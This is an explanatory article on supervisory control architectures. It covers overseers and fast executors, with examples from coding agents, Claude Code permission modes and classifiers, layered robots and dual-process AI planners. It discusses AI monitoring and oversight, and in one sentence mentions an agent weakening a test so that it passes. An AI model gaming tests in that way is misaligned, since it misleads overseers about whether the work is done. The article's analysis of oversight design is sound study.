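# Supervisory control architectures: how much control an overseer should keep over a fast executor

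## What are a fast executor and a slow overseer?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which one process does the work while a slower one sets the task, watches and corrects. A pilot with an autopilot is the familiar case. The operators of a chemical plant work this way too, as does the ground crew of a robot arm in orbit, and so, more recently, do people who let a software agent write and run code and check on it as it goes. The fast process is the executor: it chooses and carries out the individual actions. The slow process is the overseer, a person or another machine, which can change what the executor does. (Psychologists draw a similar line between fast and slow thinking, though their labels, System 1 and System 2, leave open which of the two oversees the other.)

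### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a payments program. The agent issues a command about every five seconds: it opens a file, searches for a function, changes three lines, runs the tests, reads the error, and changes the lines again. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one itself, which engineers call closing a control loop. The reviewer is a person or a second model with access to the agent's log.

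Suppose that a minute into the run the agent deletes a folder of sample invoices because it classed them as temporary files. The reviewer notices 25 seconds later and spends 10 seconds typing "restore that folder". The agent reads the message 5 seconds after that, when its current command ends. The correction delay is the time from the executor's error until the correction takes effect. Here it is 40 seconds, or eight commands, some of which may have built on the mistake. The reviewer spent most of that time not yet having noticed the error. The part of an overseer that detects trouble is called its monitor, as distinct from the part that acts on it.

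The channel carries whatever the overseer sends to the executor. In this example it carried a sentence, but in other systems it carries a goal, a vector of numbers, a limit or a bare stop signal. An intervention is any act by which the overseer alters a run in progress. The one here was mild, since the agent still chose how to restore the folder. If the reviewer had stopped the agent and typed the restoring commands by hand, that would have been a takeover, in which the overseer chooses the actions instead of the executor. Some systems hand control to a backup controller rather than a person. This is a simple, well-understood program that takes over when the executor nears a limit.

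Authority is the set of changes an overseer can impose, whether or not it ever imposes them. An overseer can have no authority even where the supervision looks serious. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

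### Sheridan's five functions

Supervisory control grew out of remote handling. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his colleague Ferrell studied mechanical arms that an operator moves from a distance. When the signal delay is long, an operator steering the arm directly has to move it, wait for the picture to come back, and move it again, which is slow. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervisory control offered a way around this. The operator sends goals, constraints and plans, and the machine at the far end reacts quickly using its own sensors. This helped even without a signal delay, because a distant human can't react fast enough when an arm is about to drop something.

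The term "supervisory control" comes from the way an office supervisor gives staff general directives, which the staff turn into detailed actions and report back on in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors and needs only a blanket authorisation to act on new information. In the broad sense, the computer only has to expand a command into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on them. The coding agent meets the strict definition, but a program that turned "repair the test" into a script of twenty commands and ran all twenty whatever happened would meet only the broad one. The supervisor may not be able to tell which kind is at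 work, because he or she sees the process only through the computer.

Sheridan breaks the supervisor's work into five functions, usually listed as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn (the 1984 report has "instruct" for "teach"). For the coding agent they come out like this:

1. Plan: decide that the payments test needs repair, and what counts as repaired.
2. Teach: write the prompt, and configure which folders and tools the agent may use.
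3. Monitor: read the log as the agent works, and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the loop to stop one task, start another or deal with an emergency.
5. Learn: work out afterwards why the invoices looked like temporary files, and plan the next run accordingly.

The functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy put the shortest feedback loop inside monitoring, where the supervisor watches and adjusts. A longer loop runs from intervening back to instructing, and the longest runs from learning back to planning. In the example, these loops might take seconds, minutes and days. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the human's work as more intermittent than continuous, which is also why one supervisor can look after several executors.

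Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the scheme to AI agents and find that the difficulty lies in its middle stages, when the supervisor oversees the agent as it works. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the autonomy she deployed the agent for, but if she checks only aggregate patterns, she notices a harm only after the pattern has formed. They therefore argue that much of the supervisor's effort has to move to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. She writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case back to her, then revises them after inspecting what happened. They keep live intervention as a complement, for cases that meet those conditions.

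The argument against reviewing every action is strongest when the reviewer is a person. A second model that cleared each command in about a second would preserve most of the agent's speed, and a similar system is already on the market. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in Anthropic's coding agent in which a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. But that classifier looks for destructive acts, such as deleting files en masse. It is much harder to tell, checking one message at a time, whether a polite reply to a journalist gives away unpublished results, which is closer to what Baum and colleagues worry about.

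### Kinds of authority

Overseers differ in what they can impose. The kinds of authority below run from least to most control over the executor's individual actions.

| Kind of authority | What the reviewer does | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asks for the payments test to pass | Every step towards it |
| Adjusting parameters | Confines the agent to one folder, or caps the length of the run | Each command within those settings |
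| Advising | Writes "the invoices are not temporary files" | Whether and how to use the advice |
| Approving or vetoing | Refuses the delete command before it runs | What to propose instead |
| Interrupting | Presses stop halfway through a command | Nothing, until the reviewer lets it resume |
| Choosing each action | Types the commands by hand | Nothing |

Sheridan and Hennessy offer an old-fashioned lift as the simplest case of supervisory control. The doors close automatically, but when the lift operator sees a passenger coming, he can interrupt with a one-bit signal by pressing the "door open" button, which reverses the doors.

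The order reflects control over single actions, not importance. Setting the goal comes lowest, yet a badly stated goal can spoil a whole run even when every command looks reasonable. For example, an agent asked to make a failing test pass can do so by weakening the test. An interruption also doesn't always prevent more than a veto. The reviewer can interrupt at any moment, but usually does so after seeing something go wrong. A veto comes before the action, which makes it more useful for a deletion that nobody can undo, but it works only if the executor waits for it.

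Most real systems combine several kinds. In Claude Code the user picks a mode, which determines who approves what. Anthropic lists a planning mode, in which the agent can read but not edit the source files, and a mode that accepts file edits and basic file operations, including deletion, without asking. Another mode bypasses permission prompts altogether. The user can also add rules for particular tools, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a tool blocks it in every mode, including the bypass mode. So the same user may set the goal, forbid a few tools in advance, leave the approval of everything else to a classifier and still be able to take over the keyboard. A single scale, such as the well-known ten-level scale of automation, has no level for that combination.

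Authority can also be divided by urgency. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, an extreme abnormality electronically triggers the emergency systems, including boron rods and high-pressure coolant. The human supervisor, who is slower but has wide authority over the plant, takes the follow-up actions and manages less threatening failures from start to finish.

### Control, oversight and the loop

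Watching and acting are separate powers, but writers on the subject use the words for them loosely. This matters in practice because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) starts from Cullen and Brennan's work on company boards, which found that some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. Cullen and Brennan define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which involves both observation and the capacity to act directly. They define oversight as indirect observation of what others do, with or without a later intervention.

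By that test, the reviewer with a stop key has control over the coding agent, and a colleague who reads the log the next morning has oversight. If the colleague then bans the delete command, her oversight gives her some control over the next run. Despite the name, an overseer usually has both control and oversight.

Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control covers operational measures that people take before or during a run to prevent failure. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, where it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The two overlap, because Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and steps in, and they accept that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. In their example, one can describe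 an inspector at the end of an automated production line as overseeing the line or as part of it. Cullen and Brennan's version is easier to apply to an executor and its overseer, because it depends on whether the overseer can change what happens next.

Manheim and Homewood maintain that some systems leave no room for live human oversight. A car's fuel injection runs too fast, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood say much the same of language models that change code in complex systems, because even active developers often do not understand the effects of a change. That seems too sweeping for coding agents. A reviewer may well miss how a three-line change affects the rounding of a payment, but can easily tell that a command deletes a folder.

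Discussions of oversight often use the phrases *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the first means that people are an active part of the system's operating cycle, and the second means that they mainly supervise and intervene only when necessary. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), defines the first more exactly, as an arrangement in which the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before the action happens. The definitions in *Human Agency and Oversight*, which come from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, are less demanding. There, a human in the loop only has to be able to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group says is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation.

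A reviewer who watches every command as it runs and can stop the agent at any time could be in the loop under the expert group's definition, but not under the Spanish one, because the agent never waits for her. Whether the executor waits is the more useful test. Claude Code's default setting asks before every file write and shell command, so a human is in the loop. In auto mode, every tool call still waits, but for a classifier, so the overseer in the loop is not human. Waiting alone is little evidence of real oversight, however. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only the appearance of oversight.

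### What more authority costs

Giving an overseer as much authority as possible can leave a fast executor waiting most of the time. Suppose the coding agent needs to run 200 commands. At five seconds each, the run takes about 17 minutes. If a person spends 15 seconds approving each command, the approvals add 50 minutes, and the executor is idle for three quarters of the run.

It is unclear how much the overseer gains from the 50 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of manual prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later count, in which users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, which would be six of the 200 commands, but 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans carefully and approve commands with little scrutiny, or most commands may be fine and plans may leave more to disagree about. We can't tell which from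 these rates, because they measure refusals rather than errors. The six refusals would be worth the 50 minutes if one of them saved a production database.

The overseer can also be wrong. Suppose the agent is about to delete a file because it has confirmed that another program regenerates it on every run. The reviewer, who has not followed the last forty commands, sees only a deletion and vetoes it. The agent then settles for a clumsier repair, which it would not have done if the reviewer had no veto. Crootof and colleagues, whom EDPS quotes, warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where human slowness delays the algorithm and human bias makes it less consistent.

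Giving an overseer more authority lets it stop more errors, but it also slows the executor and lets the overseer replace good actions with worse ones. How much authority should an overseer have when it sees the work late and is sometimes wrong where the executor is right?

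## Why separate fast action from slow deliberation?

Engineers first split control this way because careful planning takes longer than the time available to act. Suppose a robot rolls at one metre per second towards a wall 1.5 metres ahead, and its planner needs two seconds to update a map and choose a route. The robot hits the wall half a second before the plan is ready. A simple rule that reads a distance sensor twenty times a second and cuts the motors when something is close would prevent the crash, since the robot moves only five centimetres between readings. But that rule can't choose a route, so the robot needs both, and the rule must run without waiting for the planner.

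### Layered robots

Until the mid-1980s, most mobile robots perceived their surroundings, built a model of them, planned, and then acted, so each action had to wait for every earlier stage. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks instead divided the controller into layers by behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching things by halting it when sonar showed an obstacle straight ahead and steering it away from anything near. A second layer made the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds, and a third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Brooks sketched further layers for mapping and planning above these.

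All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could replace signals inside a lower one with its own, which Brooks called subsumption, while the rest of the lower layer kept running. The lower layer never waited for the higher one, so the robot still avoided walls if the exploring layer stalled.

This design proved hard to extend. Higher layers reached into the insides of lower ones, so a change low down could force engineers to rework what lay above. Several groups then arrived separately at a different arrangement, which Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998):

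- The controller runs tight feedback loops, such as following a wall. It computes each response within a short, fixed time and keeps almost no memory.
- The sequencer selects which loop should run now, and switches when conditions change or a loop fails. It keeps a record of what has happened so far.
- The deliberator does the slow work of planning and search, using predictions about the future. The other two layers carry on while it computes.

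Gat also wanted each low-level routine to detect its own failures, because a sequencer can't replace a failed routine if the failure goes undetected. In his own system, the deliberator planned only when the sequencer requested a plan, so the component that reasoned furthest ahead did not drive the robot directly.

### What designers borrowed from psychology

Psychologists had meanwhile proposed similar divisions for people. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in a paper first circulated in 1980, observed that people do a great deal without attending to it. In their model, familiar routines compete for control of behaviour, and the one that circumstances activate most strongly wins. This usually works, but it fails when a driver means to stop at a shop and follows the habitual route home instead. Norman and Shallice therefore added a supervisory attentional system, which intervenes when people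 plan, face danger or unfamiliar tasks, correct errors or resist habits. It raises or lowers the activation of the competing routines rather than choosing movements, which is more like adjusting an executor's parameters than taking over.

Designers also borrow the default-interventionist account, which the psychologist Jonathan Evans did much to develop. In this account, a fast process produces a default answer, and a slow process then accepts it, corrects it or never examines it. In the standard illustration, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people first think of ten cents. The correct answer is five, but many people never do the arithmetic. The slow process can solve the problem, but the monitor that should start it fails to do so.

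According to Roitman (2026) in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Evans also argued that the fast process first selects what a person attends to, and the slow one reasons over that selection. Even flawless deliberation can therefore rest on a biased subset of the evidence. An overseer who reads only a coding agent's own summary of its run faces the same risk.

Some researchers dispute that the mind has two systems. The theory describes System 1 as fast, effortless and unconscious, and System 2 as slow, effortful and conscious. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that these features need not occur together, and experiments have found them separately. As Roitman summarises their point, a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Other critics went further. Osman held that the evidence fits a single system whose representations vary by degree, and Kruglanski and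 Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, which differ in how complex and accessible they are.

The engineering case still holds despite this criticism, because it needs only one of the disputed features, the difference in speed. If one computation takes two seconds and another takes 50 milliseconds, a robot near a wall benefits from running them separately, whether or not either resembles conscious thought. But the other features can't be inferred from speed. A slow process isn't more accurate because it is slow, and it may be no better at noticing errors. Researchers also apply the labels inconsistently. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time, whereas *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) puts them in System 1 because they generate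 candidate solutions quickly. Each label makes sense relative to whatever the language model is paired with.

### When the split loses little

Brooks and Gat justified their layers by building robots that worked. Goel, Chen and Wierman (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, asked instead how much performance a designer gives up by splitting one control problem between two controllers. Their model is a system that drifts away from a target:

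$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B^f f_t + B^s s_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation from the target at step $t$, $f_t$ is the fast controller's action, $s_t$ is the slow controller's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how a deviation carries over to the next step, and $B^f$ and $B^s$ describe the effect of each controller's action. The slow controller can change its action only every $k$ steps, but it has forecasts of the disturbances, and its actions may carry a smaller penalty. The aim is to minimise the total penalty on deviations and actions.

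In Goel and colleagues' solution, only the slow controller optimises. At the start of each interval, it picks the action that would minimise cost if the forecasts were right and the fast controller cancelled everything left over. The fast controller then cancels what is left over at each step, without making any forecasts.

Suppose that in a small power grid, slow power costs 0.2 per unit and fast power costs 1, and the forecast demand for the next four periods is 10, 12, 8 and 10 units. The slow controller sets its output to 10 units per period. Actual demand is 10, 13, 8 and 9, so the fast controller adds three units in the second period, then absorbs two in the third and one in the fourth. The total cost is 14: 8 for slow power and 6 for corrections. Meeting the whole demand with fast power would have cost 40. If leaving demand unmet is expensive enough, a slow controller with perfect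 foresight would have chosen 9, for a total of 13.2.

How expensive it has to be follows from the bound that Goel and colleagues prove on the average cost over $T$ steps:

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{T} \le \max\left(\frac{(1+\|A\|)\,\|(B^f)^{-1}\|}{c},\,1\right)\frac{\text{OPT}}{T} + 2\,\|(B^f)^{-1}\|\,E$$

OPT is the lowest cost that anyone could achieve knowing every disturbance in advance, and $E$ is the average forecast error. The constant $c$ compares prices: a deviation costs at least $c$ times as much as a fast action of the same size. When $c$ is large enough, the factor in front of OPT falls to 1. In the grid example that happens once a unit of imbalance costs at least twice as much as a unit of fast power. If the forecasts are also exact, the last term vanishes and the split costs nothing at all. (One sentence in the paper states the price condition the wrong way round, but the formula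 and the later explanation agree.)

The split loses little when deviations are very harmful, as they are for a robot approaching a wall, when forecasts are good, and when the fast controller can cancel any disturbance. The last condition is demanding, because the model by Goel and colleagues assumes that the fast controller detects each disturbance at once and can push against it in every direction. A coding agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot undo the deletion. The model also leaves out delay, which causes much of an overseer's difficulty.

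In Goel and colleagues' result, the fast controller corrects the slow one's forecasting errors, which reverses the usual direction of oversight. The slow controller never inspects or vetoes a fast action, so a slow process can be worth having without any power to intervene, provided it plans for what the fast one will do. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on power grids that found significant inefficiency where engineers had designed the slow and fast controls independently.

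### SOFAI: choosing a solver for each problem

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) is an architecture based on the psychological models, with a fast, reactive mode and a slow, deliberative one. A separate metacognitive module, which assesses the system's own problem-solving, determines whether the fast answer is good enough.

Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, tested it on a grid of nine by nine cells. A simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding penalised cells, colours and moves. Each move cost 4 points, each violation cost 50 and reaching the goal earned 10. One move in ten failed and could land the agent in a random neighbouring cell. For each move, SOFAI went through these steps:

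1. The fast solver proposed the move with the best record from that cell, weighting reward by confidence.
2. The module accepted the move at once if the system had made more than 200 earlier moves from that cell, the journey was earning more than 80% of its usual reward and the solver's confidence exceeded 0.4.
3. If any test failed, the module estimated how much extra reward the slow solver would bring and what share of the remaining time it would use.
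4. It called the slow solver if there was time and the gain, divided by that share, exceeded a threshold. Otherwise the fast move stood.

The module picked between the two solvers at random when the slow one had almost no record. The reported runs set the threshold for comparing gain with cost at zero, so any expected improvement, however small, was enough to call the slow solver as long as time remained.

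The slow solver imitated a model of human choice. It switched attention between reaching the goal and avoiding penalties, building up a preference until it settled on a move. In a later version of the experiment, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, compared SOFAI with each solver alone, over 500 journeys on each of ten grids. These are the averages when the fast solver always chose its best-rated move:

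| Solver | Time per journey (ms) | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | 26 | −622 | 21.6 |
| Slow alone | 236 | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 100 | −156 | 16.3 |

SOFAI collected the fewest penalties and took less than half the slow solver's time, but the fast solver was quicker and the slow one found shorter routes. In their overview of the project, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), Fabiano and colleagues claim that SOFAI beat both solvers on every criterion, which the figures in the accompanying table contradict. The rewards also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 283 for SOFAI and 437 for the slow solver, so the 52-point gap between their average rewards may depend a good deal on which ten grids the researchers drew.

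The comparison across fast solvers of different quality is more convincing. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues made the fast solver choose at random some of the time. When a quarter of its choices were random, which helped it escape dead ends, SOFAI beat the slow solver on all three measures. When all of its choices were random, the module relied mostly on the slow solver, and SOFAI came close to the slow solver's results, with a reward of −213 in 207 milliseconds. Raising the module's aversion to risk to the highest setting increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22% to 34% and reduced violations per journey from 1.75 to 0.94.

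In SOFAI's planning experiments, the labels "fast" and "slow" did not always match the solvers' speeds. The "fast" solver, a fine-tuned language model, averaged 2.2 seconds per problem and produced a correct plan 71% of the time. One of the "slow" solvers, a planner called LPG, averaged 0.66 seconds and solved every problem. Combining them still helped, because LPG was more reliable and the language model's plans were often shorter. SOFAI found an optimal plan for 76% of the problems, compared with 46% for LPG alone, but it took longer, at 2.4 seconds.

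In all these versions, the slow solver replaces the fast solver's answer rather than improving it. On the grid, this means the slow solver takes over for one move. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* criticises this design in earlier SOFAI systems, which picked a solver for each problem instead of letting the two work on it together.

### The 2026 motion planner

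Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, moved the design from grids to continuous spaces with obstacles. A small neural network proposes a complete path. A checker accepts the path only if it reaches the goal without a collision, and otherwise a slower solver starts work. Yan and colleagues tried two such solvers. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a stretch of the future path, which is expensive. A control barrier function (CBF) only adjusts the next command enough to keep clear of obstacles, which is cheap. They ran each method on 500 problems in each of six kinds of environment:

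| Method | Problems solved | Mean time (ms) | Path quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 230 | 0.60 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5,708 | 0.84 |
| Network, then MPC | 85.1% | 4,979 | 0.78 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 657 | 0.80 |
| Network, then CBF | 84.1% | 983 | 0.73 |

Yan and colleagues describe combining the network with MPC as substantially faster than using MPC alone. The average time saving is 13%, mostly from easy problems. With a few large obstacles, the mean time fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds. In a long slalom, where the network almost always failed, the combination was slightly slower than MPC. Its slowest tenth of problems also took longer, starting at 8.1 seconds instead of 7.1, because the time for a hard problem includes the failed attempt as well as the full solution. For a robot with a strict deadline, that figure may matter more than the mean.

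Adding the network to CBF raised the mean time by half. Trying a fast solver first saves time only if it spends less time on all the problems than the slow solver would have spent on the ones the fast solver gets right. The network mostly gets the easy problems right, and CBF already solves those quickly.

The checker did most to preserve reliability. It let a network that solved barely a third of the problems work alongside a far better solver without lowering the success rate. But the checker had an exact map, and testing a path for collisions is much easier than finding a collision-free path. A coding agent can run tests as a similar check, though a weaker one, since code can pass them and still be wrong.

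The environment doesn't change while SOFAI or the motion planner computes. Their results are evidence that a fast first attempt can save computation, but they don't show whether a robot can avoid a wall while its planner is busy, which was the original reason for separating fast action from slow deliberation.

### Would faster hardware make the split unnecessary?

If a robot could plan in three milliseconds, it could run its planner in the same loop as its reflexes. Some models are already close to this speed. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-Perf, a calculator that predicts how fast vision-language-action models run on different hardware. These models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. For π0, a widely used model with 2.7 billion parameters, VLA-Perf predicts 314 decisions a second on a B100, an Nvidia datacentre chip,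 but only 19 on Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot. Ordinary cameras supply 24 to 60 images a second.

Jiang and colleagues then modelled a split like the one in Helix and other two-rate robot models, where the vision-language part runs less often than the part that produces movements. On Jetson Thor, each run of the slow part takes 20.3 milliseconds and each run of the fast part takes 32.3. Running the slow part ten times a second uses 203 milliseconds, which leaves time for 24.7 fast decisions, 1.30 times the rate of a single loop that runs both parts for every decision. Running the slow part five times a second raises this to 1.46 times. Even if the slow part never ran, the rate could not exceed about 1.6 times that of the single loop, because the two parts share one chip and the fast part takes up most of the loop's time.

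The gain is larger on a B100 with a fast wired connection, about 2.2 times, from 301 decisions a second to 676. But ordinary cameras don't deliver new images at even the lower rate. Over a 5G mobile connection the gain shrinks to about 1.05 times, because the network limits the speed. For a model of π0's size, then, the sceptics are largely right, because the split gives only a modest gain where speed is scarce.

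All this assumes that the model stays small, but designers can use faster hardware to run larger models instead. VLA-Perf predicts only 2.1 decisions a second for a 16.7-billion-parameter version of π0 on Jetson Thor, and 9.6 for an 81-billion-parameter version on the B100. At the slower rate, the robot from the opening example travels almost half a metre between decisions. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that larger models do tasks more accurately, so designers have a reason to build them.

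The VLA-Perf figures are calculated upper limits. In the researchers' test on a consumer graphics card, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. They also had to approximate the two-rate design, because they knew of no widely adopted open version for this type of model. The figures don't measure whether a robot arm performs better, for example by dropping fewer cups, at 25 decisions a second than at 19.

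Speed was also only part of the case for a slow controller. In Goel and colleagues' model, the slow controller is useful because it has forecasts that the fast one lacks and is cheaper to use. Faster chips don't change either advantage, and they don't speed up a human overseer. The reviewer who took 25 seconds to notice a deleted folder would take just as long if the agent ran ten times faster, and the agent would have issued ten times as many commands in the meantime.

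## What does the slow process send to the fast one?

Brooks's upper layers overwrote signals inside the lower ones, and SOFAI's slow solver supplied a finished move. Newer robots and conversational agents mostly connect the slow and fast parts more loosely, through a shared memory. The slow part writes information there, and the fast part reads the latest version whenever it acts, without waiting for an update. This preserves the fast part's speed, but it doesn't guarantee that the slow part changes what the fast part does.

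### Helix

Figure's *Helix*, a February 2025 announcement from a maker of humanoid robots, describes such a controller for a robot's head, torso, arms and hands. Two neural networks run side by side on separate chips. If someone tells the robot to pick up the ketchup, they work as follows:

1. The slow network, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, takes in the command, a camera image and the positions of the wrists and fingers.
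2. It condenses all this into one vector, a list of numbers, and writes it to shared memory in place of the last one. It does this 7 to 9 times a second.
3. The fast network, which has 80 million parameters, takes in the newest image and positions, plus whatever vector is in memory.
4. It outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

The fast network uses each vector for roughly 22 to 29 actions before the next one replaces it. Only the slow network receives the command, so the fast one depends on the vector to identify which object to pick up.

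Figure did not specify what the numbers in the vector should mean. It trained both networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. The fast network learned to reproduce the operators' movements, and training passed its errors back through the vector to adjust the slow network too. The vector therefore comes to hold whatever helps the fast network copy the movements, and training does not require it to hold anything else.

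The vector is also always out of date. Suppose the slow network runs eight times a second and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. Each vector then comes from an image that is an eighth of a second old when the fast network first reads it and a quarter of a second old when the next vector arrives. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers 6 to 12 centimetres in that time. During training, Figure gave the slow network an earlier image than the fast one, with a gap that matched the delay on the real robot, so that the fast network could learn to combine an old vector with a new image. If Figure had trained both networks on images from the same instant, the fast one would have learned to treat the vector as a description of the present.

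Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, extends the controller to the legs and adds a third network underneath, which handles balance and contact. This network has only 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. It receives only joint readings and the motion of the robot's base, not images. The 200 Hz network now outputs a target for every joint, and the new network has about five steps to track each target before the next arrives. The slow network's vector leaves much more undecided than a joint target, which leaves open only the motor commands that achieve it. The vector can stand for an errand such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, with every footstep left to the layers below.

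Both accounts come from Figure itself. The company reports that a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions without human help, but it doesn't say how many attempts failed. Neither announcement includes a test in which the vector stopped updating, which would show how much the slow network contributes once the robot is moving.

### Does the slow part need to keep up?

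Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to that test on their own design, *Fast-in-Slow*, in which the fast part is the last few layers of the slow model. The slow part reads the instruction and an image. The fast part uses the slow part's intermediate results, along with fresh images, joint readings and 3D data. On ten simulated tasks, such as closing a laptop lid, they varied how often the slow part ran, from once per action to once every eight actions. Running it once every four actions worked best, with a success rate of 69%.

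Surprisingly, updating for every action did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that staggering the two parts gives the fast one more varied observations. A fast part trained on older guidance may also learn to make better use of its own sensors. The ratios measure something different from Helix's, because the hardware couldn't run the two parts in parallel. The parts took turns, so the guidance was fresh for the first action after each update and three actions old by the fourth.

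Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OPENHELIX*, tested much longer intervals. They built an open version of the same idea, in which a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model sends a vector of 512 numbers to a smaller policy that moves a simulated arm. In their main test, the arm receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. They varied how often the large model ran, from every step of the policy to every 60 steps. No task lasted longer than 60 steps, so at that interval the large model ran once, at the start. Success hardly changed, even when the objects moved as the arm reached for them.

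To find out why, Cui and colleagues compared the vector with the model's representations of individual words while a blue block slid steadily to the left. The closest words were mostly the object, the action and the spatial relation from the instruction. The vector also stayed closer to "right" than to "left" throughout. It mostly repeated the instruction and barely responded to new images. They then added a second training task, in which the arm's movement had to be predictable from the vector alone, so that the vector would need to carry visual information too. These are the average numbers of tasks completed, over 1,000 sequences:

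| Set-up | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the large model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With the extra training task, large model every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With the extra training task, large model every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The extra training helped, but running the large model six times as often still made almost no difference. With standard instructions, the large model initially added almost nothing to the fast policy. It helped much more with instructions reworded in richer language, so its main contribution was interpreting the request.

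The large model may have made some use of images, though a single look at the scene may have been enough. When Cui and colleagues removed images from its input, the average fell from 3.45 tasks to 1.77 in a shorter test of 100 sequences. But the fast policy scored far above 1.77 with no large model at all, so part of the fall may come from a vision-language model working badly without the images it was designed for.

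The fast policy could work without updates because it had its own cameras. By itself, it succeeded with moving objects in 46% to 84% of trials, depending on how they moved. RoboFlamingo, a single-network controller that relies on a large model, succeeded in every trial with stationary objects and in none with moving ones.

So a slow process can send signals to a fast one without correcting it. Suppose the arm has to put the blue block in a drawer but picks up the pink one by mistake. A vector that encodes "blue block, drawer" is the same before and after the mistake, so it adds nothing that would make the fast policy put the pink block down. This is much like a reviewer supervising a coding agent by re-sending the original request every minute without opening the log.

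The tasks probably contributed to this result, because each was short, the instruction stayed the same while the arm was working, and little happened that required a new plan. In a four-minute kitchen errand, the robot has to move on from the dishwasher to the cupboard, and in Helix 02 the slow network is responsible for that switch. Freezing the vector halfway through such an errand would be a simple way to test whether the slow network supervises the work or only starts it.

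### Guidance that affects the action

In later designs, the slow part contributes more. Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, describe a controller for a two-armed robot from the company Astribot. Its slow part, a 3-billion-parameter model, writes to a buffer one to three times a second, and its fast part reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second. Zou and colleagues trained the slow part to predict rough movements, so its output has to be relevant to what the robot does next. Figure describes training with one delay, but Zou and colleagues drew the delay at random, between 0 and 25 camera frames, because the age of the guidance varies in use. They also send the original instruction straight to the fast part, in case the buffer loses some detail of the task.

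In a test at a popcorn stand, the robot had to pick up a cup, turn to the machine, fill the cup and put it back. With the new controller, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 17 for π0, the single-rate model from the previous section, and 11 for the slow part alone. The one-success lead over π0 means little, but the new controller made about two and a half times as many decisions a second. When the cup was in unfamiliar places, the new controller succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and the other two in 1 each.

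In a smaller test more directly relevant to oversight, Zou and colleagues told the robot to close a cabinet door in a scene where its training data nearly always showed it scooping popcorn. Under π0, the robot usually reached for the cup and closed the door only once in seven attempts, while under the new controller it closed the door three times. The fast part of such a system learns strong habits from what it sees, and an instruction has to be prominent enough to override them. These were small tests run by the robot's maker, and none varied how often the slow part updated, so the improvement could come from better use of the initial instruction rather than from later corrections.

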